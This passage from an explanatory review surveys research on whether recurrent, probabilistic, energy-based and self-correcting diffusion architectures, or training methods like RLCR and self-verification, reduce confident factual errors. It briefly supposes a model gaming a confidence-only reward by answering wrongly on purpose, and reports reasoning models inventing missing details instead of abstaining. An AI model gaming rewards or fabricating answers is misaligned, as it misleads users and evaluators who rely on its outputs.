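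FalconMamba's score of 0.7 on PopQA is also hard to attribute to missing knowledge, because the model beat Falcon on TriviaQA. PopQA requires an exact match with the expected answer. The models saw eight solved examples before each TriviaQA question but apparently none before PopQA questions, so FalconMamba may have lost points for giving answers in the wrong form.

MemoTrap scores are also ambiguous, because a high score can mean that a model has memorised little rather than that it is good at suppressing what it has memorised. Pythia's smallest version scored 72.4 and its largest 42.4, presumably because the smallest had memorised fewer proverbs.

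The task closest to what a filter does is judging whether a statement is true. The ability to recognise false statements seems to depend more on how capable the model is than on whether it uses attention. The recurrent FalconMamba scored 88.8 on this task and Falcon scored 58.1, but the attention-only Gemma-7B scored 85.2, and Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B scored only 56.2 and 52.0.

### Replacing layers in one model

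Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment that controls for much of the difference in training. They replaced a quarter or half of LLaMA3-8B's attention layers with Mamba layers. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers to untrained values in other copies of the model. They trained the new or reset layers on the same text, then gave all four versions the same instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example instructions and replies.

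Factuality here means agreement with facts about the world, and faithfulness means agreement with the prompt. The last column is the score before instruction tuning plus the reported change from tuning.

| Version of LLaMA3-8B | Factuality before tuning | Faithfulness before tuning | Faithfulness after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of attention layers reset | 43.2 | 31.4 | 35.7 |
| 25% replaced with Mamba | 42.9 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
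| 50% of attention layers reset | 39.0 | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| 50% replaced with Mamba | 39.1 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

Recurrence made almost no difference to factuality. It raised faithfulness by about four points before instruction tuning, but the attention-only models gained more from tuning and ended up equally faithful. Huang and colleagues emphasise the larger gain, but the equal final faithfulness is more important for a filter. It favours the view that training matters more than architecture.

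The experiment isn't conclusive, because all four versions kept LLaMA's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and may hold much of the model's factual knowledge. A model trained with recurrent layers from the start might store facts differently.

### Newer hybrids

Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, from scratch with a design close to that of Olmo 3, a transformer from the same institute. In Olmo 3, three out of four layers use attention limited to a window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with recurrent ones. Both models were trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

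The hybrid learned faster, reaching Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. On general question answering, it scored lower than Olmo 3 after pretraining (66.8 to 68.5) but higher after a further stage called mid-training (73.6 to 71.3). The order may have changed partly because the hybrid's mid-training used a slightly different data mix and larger batches, and its final version merged two runs.

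*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) examines which words each model predicts better. The hybrid gave the actual next word about 3.9% more probability than the transformer did for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 2.4% more for function words, such as "the". This advantage almost disappeared when the text repeated an earlier phrase. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at tracking which person had which attribute, and the transformer was better at closing brackets.

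They also compared three 1-billion-parameter models, one of them purely recurrent. The recurrent model matched the transformer on average, but when the text repeated an earlier five-token sequence, it gave the right token roughly 10% to 18% less probability. A hybrid might therefore confuse two people in a long document less often than a transformer would, while a purely recurrent model might miscopy a birthday from a search result more often.

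These differences in error don't show that either design has a better filter. The benchmarks count right answers, and the token comparison measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. To compare confident errors, researchers would also need to measure each model's confidence in its answers and let it abstain.

### Networks that carry uncertainty through their layers

A standard network computes one set of numbers at each layer, and its uncertainty becomes explicit only in its final probabilities. Probabilistic networks represent uncertainty during the computation and let it affect the steps that follow, whereas Gnosis reads a computation only after it has finished.

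Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, do this without retraining the network. Their method uses dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers in a network to zero. Developers normally use dropout only in training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on any one number. UAT-Lite keeps it on while the network answers:

1. The program runs the same input through the network M times, typically ten, with different random zeros each time.
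2. For each token, it measures how much the token's initial list of numbers, its embedding, varies between runs. The token's uncertainty U is the standard deviation of each number in the list, averaged over the list.
3. In each run, every attention layer computes its usual score a_ij for how relevant token j is to token i. It then multiplies the score by exp(−λU_i), where U_i is the uncertainty of token i estimated from the earlier runs and λ sets the strength of the effect.
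4. Softmax turns the reduced scores into attention weights, and the network continues as usual.
5. The program averages the final scores from all the runs and converts them into probabilities.

Suppose a token's scores for three others are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Softmax gives them weights of 66%, 24% and 10%. If U is 1 and λ is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.61. The scores become 1.21, 0.61 and 0.06, and the weights become 54%, 29% and 17%. An uncertain token therefore spreads its attention more evenly. Hossain and colleagues also tried reducing the attention that other tokens pay to an uncertain one, but this sharply lowered accuracy on one of their tests.

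The program measures the uncertainty in step 2 before the token's representation includes any context, so the name "Kalai" would get much the same value in a question about his birthday as in one about his research. The value therefore can't reflect that the model can answer one question correctly and not the other.

*Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents a more thorough redesign called DIRECTOR. It treats each layer's output as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. A single small network learns to reproduce all the steps from one layer to the next, and replaces the original layers. DIRECTOR makes predictions by drawing random values from these bell curves, so uncertainty at an early step carries over to later ones.

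*Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) builds randomness into the feed-forward layers. Each unit computes a mean μ and a spread σ, then passes on a value based on z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise. Training keeps the units from losing this randomness, but in the main experiment nearly all the useful activity was in the first of three layers.

### Calibration results

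The table shows calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for the language tests. Lower is better.

| Method | Network | Task | Standard → modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT-Lite | BERT-base, about 110 million parameters | Average of three classification tasks | 0.107 → 0.096 |
| DIRECTOR | Transformer with 3.4 million parameters | Whether a film review is positive | 0.070 → 0.054 |
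| DIRECTOR | Qwen-2.5, 494 million parameters | Whether a sentence from a review is positive | 0.059 → 0.055 |
| Variational neurons | Small transformer, about 2,000 stories | Next token | 0.060 → 0.044 |
| Variational neurons | Small transformer, about 20,000 stories | Next token | 0.035 → 0.051 |

Most of the gains are modest. UAT-Lite's average improvement is about 10%, although the paper's abstract gives roughly 20%, and calibration got worse on one of its three tasks. Ordinary dropout over ten runs, without the change to attention, did better, at 0.089. UAT-Lite took 22.7 times as long as the standard network.

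Variational neurons made Ruffenach's networks better at predicting text, but with more training data the networks were less well calibrated than an otherwise identical standard network. DIRECTOR's largest gain was on images, where it cut the calibration error of an 86-million-parameter network from 0.180 to 0.016.

Temperature scaling, a much simpler method that adjusts the softmax temperature, often does as well. It reduced BERT's average calibration error to 0.037 with almost no extra computation. On the film reviews, it reduced the small transformer's error to 0.029. Only one version of DIRECTOR in the main comparison had a lower error, at 0.023. But DIRECTOR did better on a test of grammatical judgement and on one of two sets of images, so temperature scaling can't reproduce all of DIRECTOR's benefits.

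SNGP, an older design with a probabilistic output layer, had the best calibration in Hossain and colleagues' comparison, with an average error of 0.010. They warn that its results are sensitive to implementation.

### From small classifiers to factual errors

These results give little evidence about whether a large model could filter out invented facts. A filter depends on discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and calibration can improve while discrimination stays the same. When there are two possible answers, temperature scaling changes the confidence figures but never their order, so it can't help a filter. DIRECTOR had almost the same limitation on the film reviews, where its AUROC was 0.808 both before and after the redesign.

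The tasks are also too different. A model can classify a film review from the text of the review, but a question about a stranger's birthday doesn't include the date. In one task, BERT had to determine whether a passage contained the answer to a question, which is closer to abstention, but it could still check the passage. Hossain and colleagues didn't test any models that generate text.

It is also unclear how well DIRECTOR works in larger models. It helped Qwen-2.5 much less than the small transformer, but the task was different and the researchers replaced only Qwen's last three layers, so size may not be the reason. Even Qwen-2.5 is tiny compared with current chatbots.

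There is still a good theoretical reason to try probabilistic networks on facts. A standard model may spread its probability over several answers because they are all correct, as when someone asks for any prime number, or because it doesn't know which one is. Random runs of a probabilistic network might tell these cases apart. The usual measure is mutual information:

mutual information = entropy of the averaged probabilities − average entropy of the separate runs

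If every run gives each of two possible answers 50%, the entropy of the averaged probabilities and the average entropy of the runs are both 0.69, so the mutual information, which is the difference between them, is zero. If half the runs give one answer 99% and the other half give the other answer 99%, the averaged probabilities are still 50% each, but each run has an entropy of only 0.06. The mutual information is then 0.64, which indicates that the network hasn't settled on an answer.

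Ruffenach found an average mutual information of 0.14 in the larger experiment, compared with almost zero for the standard network, but did not test whether wrong predictions had higher values than right ones. The measure might also fail on birthdays. If a network has learned that a stranger's birthday could be any day of the year, every run would spread its probability evenly over the dates. Because the runs would match, the mutual information would be low even though the network didn't know the answer.

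### A fair test

Researchers could start with existing models. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) lists four hybrids with reasonably close counterparts, including models from the Olmo, Ring-mini and Granite 4.0 families, though no pair is perfectly matched. Olmo's training text is public, so researchers could count how often each fact appears in it, then compare the Olmo hybrid's confidence with its counterpart's on common and rare facts.

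A stricter test would train the models from scratch:

1. Researchers train a transformer, a hybrid, a purely recurrent model and a transformer with variational neurons on the same text in the same order. The models have the same number of parameters, and the researchers repeat each run with different random starting weights.
2. The text includes invented people. Their names all appear equally often, but their birthdays appear 100 times, ten times, once or never.
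3. All the models get the same post-training, which rewards them for abstaining when they are likely to be wrong.
4. The researchers ask for every birthday and record each model's answer, its confidence and whether it abstains. They apply temperature scaling to all the models, so that differences in calibration alone don't affect the comparison.
5. They compare the models' AUROC, and the number of wrong answers that remain when each model answers the same share of questions.

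The comparison should use versions of the models that have learned equally many birthdays. Otherwise, a hybrid that learns faster would make fewer errors just because it had learned more. The standard transformer should also answer each question as many times as the variational one does in its random runs, since agreement between repeated answers is already a useful signal.

If one design consistently had a higher AUROC than the others, by more than the variation between random starts, that would be good evidence for the architectural view. If it had an advantage only before post-training, as the Mamba layers did in LLaMA, training could supply the same benefit without a new architecture. Testing models of several sizes would show whether any advantage grows or shrinks with size.

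## Do models built to check and revise their drafts make fewer errors?

Two newer kinds of network have a step for checking and revising a draft, which the recurrent, hybrid and probabilistic networks lack. Energy-based transformers score a prediction and improve it before using it. Self-correcting diffusion models fill in a passage, then redo doubtful tokens. These designs come closest to building a filter into the network, but their developers have mostly tested them on mathematics, code and fluency, and have hardly tested them for false statements.

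### Improving a prediction before using it

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, built energy-based models, the kind LeCun favours. They trained transformers to compute the energy, a score that is lower for better candidates, of predictions of the next token. The model works like this:

1. It starts with a random prediction, a list of numbers that covers the whole vocabulary.
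2. It computes the energy of this prediction, given the text so far.
3. It computes the gradient, which is how fast the energy would rise if each number in the prediction increased.
4. It shifts the numbers in the direction that lowers the energy, then goes back to step 2.

As a formula,

ŷ_(i+1) = ŷ_i − α ∇E(x, ŷ_i)

Here x is the text so far, ŷ_i is the prediction after i steps, E is the energy, ∇E is its gradient and α is the step size.

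Suppose the text is "The dog chased the" and only "cat" or "ball" can follow, so the prediction is a single number p, the probability of "cat". Suppose also that the energy is (p − 0.7)², which makes the gradient 2(p − 0.7). With α = 0.25 and a starting value of 0.1, the first steps are:

| Step | p | Energy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.360 | −1.20 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.090 | −0.60 |
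| 2 | 0.550 | 0.023 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.006 | −0.15 |

Each step halves the distance to 0.7, where the energy is lowest. The model can also start from several random predictions and keep the one that ends with the lowest energy. The researchers call this self-verification.

During training, the researchers run these steps on ordinary text and adjust the weights to bring the final prediction closer to the token that came next. The steps therefore lead towards the prediction that best fits the training text. If that text never gives Kalai's birthday, extra steps only bring the prediction closer to a spread of probability over many dates, not to the correct date.

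The language models in this study also write one token at a time and never revise earlier ones. They check each token before writing it but don't check the finished answer, so part of LeCun's objection to the usual generation loop also applies to them. Gladstone and colleagues also built a version that refines a whole output at once, but their main experiments with it used only images.

### What the energy experiments measured

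The best-known claim for these models is that their scaling rate is "up to 35%" higher than that of a strong standard transformer. The scaling rate is how quickly a model's prediction error falls as researchers add data, parameters or computation, so a model with a higher rate can still have a higher error at the sizes tested. The largest models tested had 800 million parameters. For language, the advantage was clear when the researchers added data or layers, but slight when they compared models by total parameters or computation.

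They also compared two small models with the same training set-up. The table shows perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

| Text | Standard transformer | Energy-based transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
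| Questions about a given passage (SQuAD) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Elementary maths questions | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| Closing brackets | 131.5 | 125.3 |

The energy-based model did worse on text like its training data but better on three of the four other tests. The researchers take this as a sign that it generalises better.

The second claim is that extra computation improves the energy-based model by up to 29% more than the standard one. The standard model did not improve at all, because its computation for each token is fixed and the models in this study were too small to benefit from writing out their reasoning. The 29% therefore shows that the extra steps help, but not that they work better than written reasoning. Self-verification became more useful with training. Keeping the best of five predictions improved results by 4% to 8% early in training and by 10% to 14% later.

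None of these language tests measures factual accuracy. SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer, and the other tests involve mathematics or brackets. Gladstone and colleagues reported perplexity because models this small get few answers right on many benchmarks.

The energy could still be a useful confidence signal. It was lower for easily predicted words such as "the" and "but", and higher for words such as "fox" and "problem". But "fox" is hard to predict in most sentences even when it is correct. A filter also has to compare answers to different questions, and training does not directly make their energies comparable. The steps depend only on how the energy changes as the prediction changes, so adding 5 to the energy of every possible answer to one question would not change the steps or the final answer. Energies may still end up on roughly the same scale, as the word examples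 suggest, but the main experiments don't test whether they separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Other energy-based language models

An ordinary transformer is quite close to an energy-based one. In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) defined an energy with one term for attention and one for the feed-forward layers. One step down this energy does almost the same computation as one transformer layer. Their network repeats that step with the same weights rather than using different weights in each layer. They proved that the energy eventually falls under certain conditions, but networks that meet those conditions do not necessarily perform best. They tested on Shakespeare, nested arithmetic and web text. If a nearly standard transformer can be described this way, having an energy is not enough to show that a network checks its answers.

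Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEBFM*, trained larger energy-based language models, with up to 1.03 billion parameters. The model uses the energy to adjust an extra internal state, then passes that state to an ordinary output layer. This design differs from Gladstone and colleagues', so the study isn't a replication of their work. The published training settings use a single adjustment step, so there is little repeated checking.

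These models predicted new text better than standard ones that had trained on the same number of tokens, and did better on most of 26 further tasks. On two of the three collections of training text, they matched the standard models' final results with 1.0 billion and 1.6 billion fewer tokens. However, computing the gradient takes extra work for every token, so the comparison is less favourable than it sounds. One of the tasks, QA-Wikidata, tests factual knowledge, but its score measures accuracy, not whether the model recognises its errors.

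### Why a diffusion model needs to revise

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks. At each step, it predicts a token for every remaining blank but fills in only some of them, often those whose predicted tokens have the highest probabilities. The ordinary version never changes a token after filling it in.

Developers train the network by blanking out random tokens in real text and having it restore them. The tokens left visible are always the original ones, so the network gets no practice at finding wrong ones.

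Filling several blanks at once also creates errors. Suppose a model gives equal probability to two birthdays for someone, 31 January and 15 June. If an autoregressive model writes "31", it will then write "January". A diffusion model that fills in the day and the month at the same step chooses each independently. A quarter of the time it produces 15 January, and another quarter 31 June, which doesn't exist. Some of the errors that diffusion models fix through self-correction are therefore ones that autoregressive models mostly avoid.

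### Finding the doubtful tokens

*Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) divides correction into a detector, which picks out suspicious tokens, and an action, which determines what happens to them. Recent designs differ mostly in the detector.

In *Don't Settle Too Early*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their model, RemeDi, a second stack of layers that produces a confidence score for every position. To train it, they blanked out some tokens in real text and replaced up to 10% of the others with random ones. The model learned to give original tokens high scores and replacements low scores. At each step, RemeDi keeps the tokens with the highest scores and blanks the rest, including ones it filled in earlier. In one example, it wrote "left for the pies", blanked "left" and later filled in "used" instead.

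This training raised scores on four tests of mathematics and code by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. RemeDi also revised more on harder problems. On a mathematics test, it blanked about 9 tokens per 32-token block for the easiest problems and about 14 for the hardest, of which it still solved only 19%.

PRISM, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, has the clearest definition of what its detector measures:

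quality of a token = P(that token | all the other tokens in the draft)

Kim and colleagues blank out parts of a real text, let the model fill in a blank, and train a small added component to predict whether the new token matches the original. They prove that, with unlimited data, this component learns exactly the probability in the definition. In "I eat a apple strudel", the "a" has low quality because "an" fits much better. But "school" can also have low quality in "I ___ to school", because many other places would fit. They consider this harmless, since the model can fill in the blank again.

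*BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a checker on that model's own mistakes. It takes guesses the model made when most of the text was blank and puts them into a fuller draft, so the checker learns to catch errors that become visible only after more text is filled in. A token again counts as correct if it matches the one in the training text.

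Yao's method, token-to-mask refinement, requires no training. It blanks a token when the model's own probability for it falls below 70%.

### Redoing or replacing

LLaDA2.1, a diffusion model with built-in editing, replaces a token immediately if it gives another token a probability above 50%. This rule can leave obvious errors in place. In *Targeted Remasking* (2026), Yao gives the example "He felt very purple". The model gave "purple" a probability of 0.002%, but its best alternatives, "sad" and "happy", had only 12% and 11%, so it made no change. Token-to-mask refinement blanks "purple" without needing a confident alternative.

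A blank may also mislead the rest of the passage less than a wrong word does. Yao put different words into the sentence "I went to ___ and visited the ___ Tower" and recorded the model's prediction for the second gap:

| First gap | Prediction for the second gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| France | Eiffel | 97% |
| Left blank | Eiffel | 82% |
| banana | Eiffel | 33% |
| Japan | Tokyo | 91% |

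If the traveller went to France, "Japan" is an error that leads to a second, highly confident error. The resulting sentence is coherent, so a detector that looks for words that don't fit would find nothing to flag.

To compare the actions fairly, Yao used the same detector throughout and changed only what happened to the tokens it flagged. Yao tested a 16-billion-parameter version of LLaDA2.1 on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 maths word problems. Without any correction, the model solved 86.6% of them.

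| Detector | Replace at once | Blank and redo |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.1's own rule | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Sensitivity to hidden context, checked rarely | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Sensitivity to hidden context, checked often | 85.2% | 89.4% |
| Low probability of the current token | 89.4% | 91.1% |

Redoing was better in every row, by only about three problems in the first row and about 23 in the last. Redoing took more than twice as much computation in the last row, but LLaDA2.1's editing didn't catch up when Yao gave it more computation too.

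The detector matters less than this table suggests when plenty of computation is available. On this test, a good detector mainly made revision more efficient. Blanking tokens at random, with a high limit on repeats, reached 91.3%, but it took about five times as many passes through the network as blanking the low-probability ones.

The result may not hold for every diffusion model. In *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from the start to replace wrong tokens without blanking them first. It produced more fluent text than earlier diffusion models when filling in many tokens at once. The researchers argue that replacing tokens this way can be twice as efficient, because it takes one step instead of two.

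### What the revisions fixed

*Targeted Remasking* also classified LLaDA2.1's errors on 1,098 Chinese elementary maths problems:

| | Replace at once | Blank and redo |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning, garbled final answer | 155 | 91 |
| Wrong reasoning | 39 | 38 |

In a typical garbled answer, the model worked out 18 and then wrote 188. Redoing answers removed many of these errors but left the number of reasoning errors almost unchanged. The detector could find the conflict in a garbled answer because the draft already contained the right one, much as people notice a typing slip when they know which key they meant to press.

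Even this benefit depends on the set-up. In *Remask, Don't Replace*, the same model solved about 92% of these problems with either action, so most of the garbling was apparently gone before redoing could help. On a programming test, redoing lowered the score in one of the two papers and raised it in the other.

*Remask, Don't Replace* reports results on 17 benchmarks, and redoing parts of the draft improved the score on 15. The test closest to factual recall is TriviaQA, which has 17,944 general-knowledge questions. Accuracy there rose from 53.18% to 53.24%, a gain of about 11 correct answers, with 2.6 times as many passes through the network. The score counts only right answers, so it doesn't show whether the low-probability detector could have picked out the wrong ones.

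Blanking and refilling tokens also failed to help models that had never been trained to correct errors. On GSM8K, one such model lost 0.3 points and another gained less than 0.1. The architecture of all these models allowed this kind of revision, but it clearly helped only those trained to correct errors, so the benefit seems to depend on that training.

### Is checking easier than generating?

Gladstone and colleagues justify their design by arguing that verifying a solution is easier than generating one. Their example is a maze. A maze with 20 two-way forks in a row has about a million routes, but checking one takes only 20 steps. They add that a checker trained on small mazes may work on larger ones, because the rule for a valid path stays the same. Proofs are similar, which is why a program can check a proof that took months to find.

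In both cases, everything needed to check an answer is available, because the walls are in the maze and the rules of logic are known. The hard part is searching for the answer. A stranger's birthday has at most 366 possible dates to search, but the model lacks the information to pick the right one, and a checker would need that same information. If a model could reliably tell whether any given date was right, it could try them all and keep the one that passed.

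Kalai and colleagues prove that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. This doesn't justify the assumption, because both tasks can still be impossible, as they are in the birthday example.

Checking might help with a fact the model has only half learned. Suppose a model gives the right date a probability of 5% and divides the rest equally among 364 others, giving each about 0.26%. If it samples a date from these probabilities, it will be right one time in 20. If it compares the dates and picks the most probable one, it will be right every time. People can similarly recognise an answer they couldn't recall. But an ordinary model can also make this comparison, using the probabilities it already computes. A built-in checker adds something only if it has information that those probabilities leave out.

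Energy-based transformers use the same function to generate and to check, so they are not an obvious source of such information. Gladstone and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a separate generator can learn to exploit a checker's weaknesses. But it is a drawback when a fact is missing, because the checker also lacks whatever the generator hasn't learned. None of the energy or diffusion experiments described here tests the assumption on facts that a model never learned.

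### Consistency and truth

The diffusion detectors measure how well a token fits the rest of the draft, judged by the patterns in the training text. This often goes together with truth, but four possible drafts of a birthday show how they can differ:

| Draft | True? | Likely verdict of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 31 June | No | Rejects it, because the day and month conflict |
| 15 June, for someone whose birthday the model never learned | Almost certainly not | Gives it a low score, as it would any other date |
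| A wrong date that hundreds of web pages repeat | No | Accepts it |
| The right date, where most pages give a wrong one | Yes | May reject it |

The second row is more promising than it looks, because a filter could withhold the answer on seeing a sign that no date has much support. But these designs respond to that sign by trying again. With Yao's settings, the model would blank the day and month up to three times and then keep whatever it had last filled in. It might fill in the same date every time, because it always chooses its most probable token.

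Liu and colleagues describe this kind of loop. When the context gives little guidance, their checker can keep rejecting a token that the generator keeps producing. They break the loop by temporarily exempting recently blanked positions from checks, which saves computation but leaves the guess in the text. A model could instead write "I don't know" after repeated rejections. Abstaining would be a third action alongside replacing and redoing, and developers would have to train the model to do it or write a rule for it. An ordinary model could also abstain based on its own token probabilities.

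A low score is also an unreliable sign that the model was guessing. *NAVIRA* (Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues, 2026) points out that PRISM can keep removing valid tokens because they are rare or specific to their context. These probably include correct but little-known names and dates. *NAVIRA* modifies PRISM to blank the rejected tokens before computing replacements, so that the errors no longer influence the new text. This made the writing of a 170-million-parameter model more fluent, but the paper did not test whether it was more accurate.

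### The result that would count

The test proposed for recurrent and hybrid networks would also suit these designs. It would compare a model that has a built-in checker with an ordinary autoregressive one. Because checking takes extra computation, the two models should also use the same total amount, both in training and on each question.

Suppose each model answered 5,000 questions about rarely mentioned facts, and the ordinary model got 10% of them wrong while the model with the checker got 8% wrong. That difference is about three and a half times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

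As in the earlier test, the two models would have to know the same share of the facts. Researchers would also rank the checking model's answers by its token probabilities, to compare with the ranking by its checker's scores. The design would provide a better filter if the checker's scores left fewer wrong answers than either the token probabilities or the ordinary model's best confidence signal.

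## How far has training alone reduced confident errors?

A built-in checker is worth its extra computation only if training can't give an ordinary network the same ability. Researchers have tried to train that ability without altering the architecture, by changing what reinforcement learning rewards. One method rewards a model for stating its confidence honestly, and another rewards it for correctly judging whether its own solutions are right.

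### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. In their method, called RLCR, the model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and then writes down a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

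reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

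The model scores highest on average when the confidence it states equals its probability of being right. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

This second property keeps a model from gaining by answering wrongly on purpose. If the reward were the confidence penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state zero confidence and lose nothing. Deliberate errors could also score higher if the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared. An answer with an even chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberate error.

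RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain, though. A guess at a stranger's birthday, stated with a confidence of 1/365, earns slightly more than zero reward on average. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to answer every question and give guesses a low confidence, which leaves the user or a program to filter out the low-confidence answers.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two passages. They removed one or both of these passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. A comparison model got only the ordinary reward. They also tried estimating that model's confidence in two other ways, using a separate classifier of the same size trained to predict its errors and using the average probability of its answer tokens. They then tested everything on six other question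 sets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics.

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tests: right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
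| Ordinary reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one point. Its discrimination improved less. Its AUROC of 0.69 is just below the usual published range, and the ordinary model's token probabilities did better on HotpotQA without any confidence training. Damani and colleagues describe that baseline as poor, but only its calibration is. RLCR's stronger result is on the other tests, where its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones clearly better than any of the alternatives.

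Most of the improvement in calibration came from the new reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers left that analysis out of the RLCR model's output, the model's error was still just 0.09, and its answers were less than half as long.

A model trained on HotpotQA may also learn an easy kind of doubt, because it can see from the prompt that a passage is missing, but the prompt doesn't show it what is missing from its own memory. In a second experiment, which used mathematics problems for training, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics, compared with 0.78 for the separate classifier. A short warm-up on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis raised RLCR to 0.78 as well, but the model's accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. On subjects it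 had not trained on, the RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

### Training a model to judge its own solutions

A model that gets better at solving problems does not necessarily get better at spotting its mistakes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite analyses in which most of the apparent self-checks in a model's reasoning had little effect on its final answer. They therefore trained models only to judge:

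1. The model solves each of a batch of mathematics problems eight times.
2. A program compares the results with the known answers and labels each one right or wrong.
3. The researchers discard malformed answers and problems the model never solved. From the rest, they pick equal numbers of right and wrong answers, spread over many problems.
4. The model sees a problem with one of its own answers and says whether the answer is correct. Only a correct verdict earns a reward.

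For comparison, they trained the same models in the ordinary way to solve the problems. They then tested how well each version judged another model's solutions and how many problems it solved on six mathematics tests.

| Qwen2.5 model | Judging: before training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
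| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The models trained to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, although they were never rewarded for a solution. They also wrote less. The largest averaged 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 for its counterpart.

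In the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest tested, practice at solving problems improved judging nearly as much as practice at judging did. This result is an exception to Chen and colleagues' claim that better solving doesn't bring better judging, and it suggests the method may add little to a frontier model. A judge that is right 69.5% of the time is also a weak filter, since guessing would score 50%.

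Another experiment tested whether models could recover from errors. The researchers took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and let the 7-billion-parameter models continue from there. The version trained to judge reached the right answer more often than either the original or the version trained to solve. Training alone had therefore raised the rate of recovery, which LeCun assumes to be zero in his formula for how errors compound.

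Training a model to judge answers also made its verdicts useful for choosing among its own attempts at the same problem. For the smallest model, adding these verdicts to a majority vote raised the score on three of four tests by 1.2 to 3.4 points, though the 3.4-point gain is one extra problem out of 30. Without that training, adding the verdicts mostly made no difference or lowered the score.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a model can check an answer by working through the problem again. It can't check a fact such as someone's birthday that way, and the study doesn't show whether practice at judging answers would help a model recognise that it had guessed the date.

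### When reasoning training weakened abstention

In 2025, several results suggested that training models to reason made them worse at withholding answers. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. A model passes by pointing out the problem, expressing uncertainty or saying "I don't know".

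The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average. They often invented the missing details, and sometimes gave a definite answer after writing out doubts about it. More computation for reasoning raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further. Model size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

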